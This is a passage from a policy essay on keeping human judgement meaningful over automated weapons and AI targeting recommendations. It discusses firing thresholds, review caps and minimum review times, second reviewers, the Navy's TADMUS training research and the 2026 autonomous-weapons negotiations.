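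Somebody must also decide how sure the system should be before it fires. In a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, the management professor Michael Santoro argues that this decision belongs to the people who design and authorise the system. Every rule for firing trades missed threats against attacks on harmless people, and he thinks an operator under pressure can't strike that balance consistently. If *W* is the harm done by a wrong shot and *M* the harm done by a missed threat, firing is worthwhile only when the chance that the threat is real exceeds

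*W* ÷ (*W* + *M*)

If shooting at a harmless target and failing to shoot at a hostile one are equally bad, the threshold for firing is a 50% chance that the target is hostile. If a wrong shot is ten times as bad, the threshold is 91%. A sailor with 46 seconds would struggle to work out how much danger to an airliner is acceptable, but commanders can decide that beforehand and take responsibility for it. The rule still depends on how accurately the system estimates the chance that a target is hostile. A system set up for an empty ocean will overestimate that chance beside a busy airport unless somebody adjusts it.

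### Watching the system instead of the shot

Santoro would still have operators monitor the system during the fighting. They would step in if they saw signs that it was going wrong as a whole, such as a pattern of attacks drifting away from what its designers expected. He thinks this is more realistic than asking them to overrule individual decisions. He bases his argument on how people behave under stress and reports no trial of the arrangement.

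Counting attacks would often reveal a fault too late. Patriot batteries fired in only 11 engagements in 2003, and their second shootdown of a friendly aircraft came less than two weeks after the first. Operators would learn more by watching how the equipment handles ordinary traffic. If a working IFF system gets replies from 99% of friendly aircraft, three or more out of ten known friendly flights would fail to reply only about once in 9,000 times. A watch officer on the *Gettysburg* who had counted missing replies could have suspected the IFF well before the ship fired at anything. Watching ordinary traffic might also have exposed the misaligned radar near Tehran.

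This kind of monitoring can't catch a fault that ordinary traffic never triggers, like the radar interference that created a false missile in 2003. It also needs someone who is allowed to switch off automatic fire based on a count of missing replies. That order is hard to give during an attack, so the captain should decide beforehand how many are enough.

### Command instead of control?

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that "meaningful human control" is the wrong standard for armed forces because it assumes that machines have little autonomy and people manage every step. The paper proposes *meaningful human command*, which borrows from *mission command*, the way many Western armies direct their own soldiers. Under mission command, a commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets the acceptable risk and the constraints, and monitors progress,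 while subordinates choose how to carry out the operation.

Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues use, distinguishes command from control. Command includes responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability, while control is narrower and mostly concerns carrying out orders. A commander could therefore keep command of a group of drones without approving each action.

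Santoro's proposal and this one both have people make the important decision earlier, but this one gives the machine more freedom. Santoro wants rules and trade-offs fixed in the design. Mission command works because a subordinate understands what the order is for and can depart from its details when they no longer serve that purpose. A platoon leader told to clear a road will stop if he finds a wedding party on it, even if his orders didn't mention that possibility. Hepworth and colleagues rate several principles of mission command as applying to machines only in some contexts, and they illustrate their concept with an imagined operation. Until tests show that a machine can recognise when its orders no longer fit, fixed limits are safer for lethal force.

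Fixed limits can also fail, because nobody can foresee every situation. On the night the *Gettysburg* fired at jets returning to their carrier, commanders changed the plan for those jets. A rule written that afternoon, assuming all the jets would be back by a certain time, would have been wrong by the evening.

Santoro answers the objection by asking why one tired operator would handle a situation better if it is too strange for a model trained on a great deal of data. Often she wouldn't, but his argument is about an operator who has no more information than the system. The *Gettysburg*'s crew could have asked the carrier whether any jets were still flying, which was information their own combat system didn't have. A person can also hold back without knowing what she is looking at. That is sensible if she sees an odd-looking building but dangerous if she sees an odd-looking missile, so the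 limits should include a rule, set in advance, for cases that don't fit them.

### How many cases, and how long for each?

Where people review individual cases, the simplest protection is a cap on how many each person may decide. After newspapers exposed American laboratories that rushed smear tests for cervical cancer, Congress passed a law in 1988 that led to the current limit of 100 slides per person per day, spread over at least eight hours. That allows an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each name in Gaza. At that rate, a person would get through 1,440 names in eight hours.

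The laboratory rule also requires a second look at a sample of slides that the first person passed as normal. Both requirements would suit a military headquarters mainly because compliance is easy to inspect. A cap can fail if managers treat it as a quota to fill, or if officers approve forty targets as a single "case". A cap also gives more power to whoever chooses which cases reach the reviewer.

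A minimum review time would stop the quickest approvals. Policy Bytes proposes five seconds, relying heavily on the driver studies, whose results suggest that this is usually enough time to react but not to understand the scene. Five seconds would also allow 720 approvals an hour. This minimum would rule out only the most careless approvals, and a headquarters that treated it as an adequate review would be worse off than one with no minimum.

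Some evidence suggests that forced delays help. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people made decisions about meals with advice from an AI. Some had to wait for the advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to give their own answer first. As a group, they followed wrong advice less often than people who received it immediately with an explanation. But participants liked the most effective designs least, so busy officers would probably look for ways around them. A reviewer could also wait out a forced delay without studying the photograph.

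Commanders can also route work according to how busy people are. US Air Force researchers Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell tested a version of this in 2007. People directed simulated drones while software estimated their mental workload from signals such as brain activity, and the task became easier when the estimate was high. They did better than people who got no help or got the same kind of help at random. Setting the workload threshold for help separately for each person worked better than using a group average.

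Helping an overloaded operator is easier than handing her case to someone else. The new person must first work out what is going on, which can take more time than the handover saves. A force under attack may also have nobody to spare, because the event that overloads one operator usually overloads those around her too. A strike cell can route work without brain sensors by watching the length of the queue and how fast each person is approving cases, then sending work elsewhere before reviews become too short.

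### Better evidence and a second reader

More time helps little if everything on the screen supports the same answer. One remedy is to show the evidence against a recommendation next to the evidence for it. On the *Vincennes*, a line showing the airliner's altitude over the previous three minutes would have contradicted the shouted reports of a descent. In a targeting cell, the screen could show the date of the oldest record supporting a label, and any analyst's objection, before the user reaches the approve button. The checks that Palantir added to Maven after Minab follow the same idea.

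Like those checks, such a display can miss facts that its software can't reach, so it should also list the searches that found nothing. An entry such as "No recent image found" gives the supervisor a reason to wait, which they could miss if they saw an empty box and took it for a clean record.

A second reviewer who works from different data can supply information missing from the first reviewer's screen. For a list of buildings, he might get a recent photograph of each one without its database label and identify the place. He couldn't defer to the database because he wouldn't have seen it. Suppose the first reviewer catches 70 of 100 wrong recommendations. If the second catches half of all errors, and is just as likely to catch the ones the first missed, 15 get through instead of 30.

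A second reader can still fail if his doubts don't reach the person deciding, as happened with the reports of children in Uruzgan. He therefore needs a direct line to whoever approves the strike, and a rule that his objection stops the strike until somebody resolves it. That rule will sometimes delay a good strike, but the delay does little harm when the target is a building, which can't move.

### What the Navy learned after the *Vincennes*

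The US Navy has done some of the most relevant research on helping people decide under pressure. In 1990, after the *Vincennes* shootdown, it started the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme. Psychologists and engineers worked with naval officers in simulated air-defence battles involving ambiguous aircraft near a coast, and developed new training and displays.

One form of training taught people what stress does and how to manage it, then gradually exposed them to the noise, time pressure and workload they would face. In 1996, Teri Saunders and colleagues, some of whom worked on the programme, combined 37 studies of this approach, with 1,837 participants in total. Training correlated more strongly with lower anxiety about performing (about 0.51) than with better performance under stress (about 0.30). A correlation of 0.30 is equivalent to 65% of trained people scoring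 in the top half, compared with 35% of untrained people. That is a useful gain, though many of the studies dealt with ordinary anxieties rather than combat.

Another form of training changed how crews talk. In a study reported in 1999, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty taught naval teams to notice when a colleague was overloaded and to pass him information before he asked for it. In one version, the leader also gave brief, regular summaries of the situation so that others could notice if his understanding differed from theirs. The trained teams improved and did better in simulated battles than a comparison group. Volunteering information saves time, but it can also spread a mistake faster, such as the false report of a descent that a petty officer volunteered on the *Vincennes*.

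Marvin Cohen and colleagues addressed that problem by teaching officers to question their own explanations. An officer who thinks an aircraft is hostile first describes where it came from, what its mission is, and what it should do next if he is right. He then looks for facts that don't fit. In one exercise, the instructor tells him that an infallible crystal ball has shown his assessment to be wrong, and he must explain how the same evidence could have arisen. Trained officers noticed more conflicting evidence and came up with more alternative explanations. The method also teaches them to ask whether they have time to do this, since a long search for other explanations could be fatal when a missile is close.

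The programme's experimental display applied many of these ideas. It showed how an aircraft's height and speed had recently changed, and listed the evidence for and against each explanation of what the aircraft was doing, along with the assumptions each explanation needed. In small simulator tests with experienced officers, crews kept better track of the most important aircraft and spent less time asking one another for basic facts when they had the display.

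These results are encouraging, but they come from simulators, where the researchers knew which aircraft were hostile and the participants knew that nobody would die. The results don't show how many wrong shots the training has prevented at sea. Thirty-four years after TADMUS began, the inquiry into the *Gettysburg* still found that crew members weren't speaking up insistently enough. The Navy evidently knew how to train for this problem long before it made sure that every ship was ready for it.

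### What have governments agreed?

International rules could require some of these remedies, but governments have so far agreed mainly to keep working on such rules. They are negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be legally binding.

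About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference hadn't given a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement" and noted that a binding treaty was still possible. Both reactions are fair, because ten years of talks have produced a task with a deadline but no obligations for any army.

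Besides limits on target types, the ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or that look for people as targets. It argues that such weapons would be likely to hit civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The ban would keep machines from making the judgements about people that they are least suited to make, but it wouldn't cover software that recommends people as targets to a human officer.

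States had already weakened some of the wording on supervision. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes before the experts adopted a set of agreed elements in September. The final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. An officer who sets limits in advance needs the system to be at least predictable and reliable for those limits to work.

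States even disputed the order of the words. The draft referred to human judgement and control, but the final text has "control and human judgment". According to OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, an account by a South Korean campaigner who attended, Egypt objected that putting control first might let a state comply just by fitting a safety device. The United States led the states that favoured the change. Ireland and Norway secured an added sentence requiring people to judge which measures the law of war calls for and to carry them out, regardless of how control works.

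Governments already read these phrases differently. Turkey said at the September talks, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that the phrases create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control of a weapon. At a later meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that each state should decide what form human control takes. A state could accept the agreed elements and still give an operator only two seconds to decide.

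None of the main texts sets a time or workload standard that an inspector could test. The December draft calls on states to provide training and understandable displays, make sure people can switch a weapon off in time, and reduce automation bias as far as possible. It doesn't set a minimum decision time, a maximum number of cases or a required catch rate, and neither do the ICRC's proposals. Directive 3000.09 calls only for "appropriate" judgement. Published accounts of the September text mention no such figure.

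A treaty could require each state to set a maximum pace of review for each kind of system, test its reviewers at that pace with planted errors, and keep the results for inspection. A single limit for all weapons would be a mistake, because a useful check takes different amounts of time on a ship and in an office. The law on smear tests shows that a government can regulate the workload of people who search images for rare problems.

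The talks also leave out much of the work where such a limit would be most practical. The December draft covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. If software proposes 2,000 buildings and an officer approves each in 36 seconds, the system seems to fall outside the definition because a human has intervened.

### A warship and a strike cell

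The earlier examples of a ship facing low-flying missiles and a cell reviewing a list of buildings show why the same remedy can help in one case and do harm in another.

| Remedy | Ship's air-defence crew | Planned-strike cell |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Essential; they replace approval of the fastest shots | Useful for ruling out types of building |
| Five-second minimum | Dangerous against the faster missile | Far too short |
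| Cap on cases | Impossible, since the enemy sets the number | Effective |
| Evidence against | Height history and IFF status beside the label | Age of records, recent images, past objections |
| Second reviewer | The carrier or another ship, over a link tested beforehand | An analyst who sees the photograph without the label |
| Watching for faults | Tallies of known friendly flights | Slow checks of a random sample |

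The ship's crew had about 46 seconds to judge the slower missile and 1.7 seconds to judge the faster one. Requiring at least five seconds for each judgment would use up a small part of the first period, but in the second case it would delay the interceptor by 3.3 seconds, during which the missile would travel another 2.2 kilometres towards the ship. The captain should therefore decide how to handle the faster kind of missile before entering dangerous waters. He might allow automatic fire only at supersonic objects flying just above the sea from a direction with no friendly aircraft, and only until his next scheduled review.

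For anything slower or higher, an operator would have to approve the shot after one check that the crew had agreed on and practised, such as reading the height history aloud. One officer would only watch the air picture, so that a surface gun battle couldn't distract everyone at once. These measures could still fail if a friendly jet flew low and fast into the automatic zone, so the carrier should have to warn the ship of any change to the flight plan, and the ship should confirm the warning.

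The strike cell has 2,000 recommendations and two officers working a ten-hour shift. Its commander could wait instead of speeding up the officers or letting the software approve buildings. Suppose 1,600 of the recommendations are isolated military equipment in recent photographs and take two minutes each to review, while the other 400 are buildings with older records and take 15. Reviewing the whole list would take about 153 hours, which is nearly eight days for two officers or one shift for 16. If the commander has neither the time nor the officers, he can strike the most important targets and leave the rest until somebody has reviewed them.

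Sorting the list creates a new risk, because a building with a wrong date in its record could end up in the two-minute pile. The cell can check for this by giving a random sample from that pile the full 15 minutes. If 2% of the pile is misplaced, a sample of 100 will include at least one such case about 87% of the time. Reviewing that sample takes 25 hours of work. If the review finds a school, the commander should stop using the two-minute pile until his staff know how the school got there.
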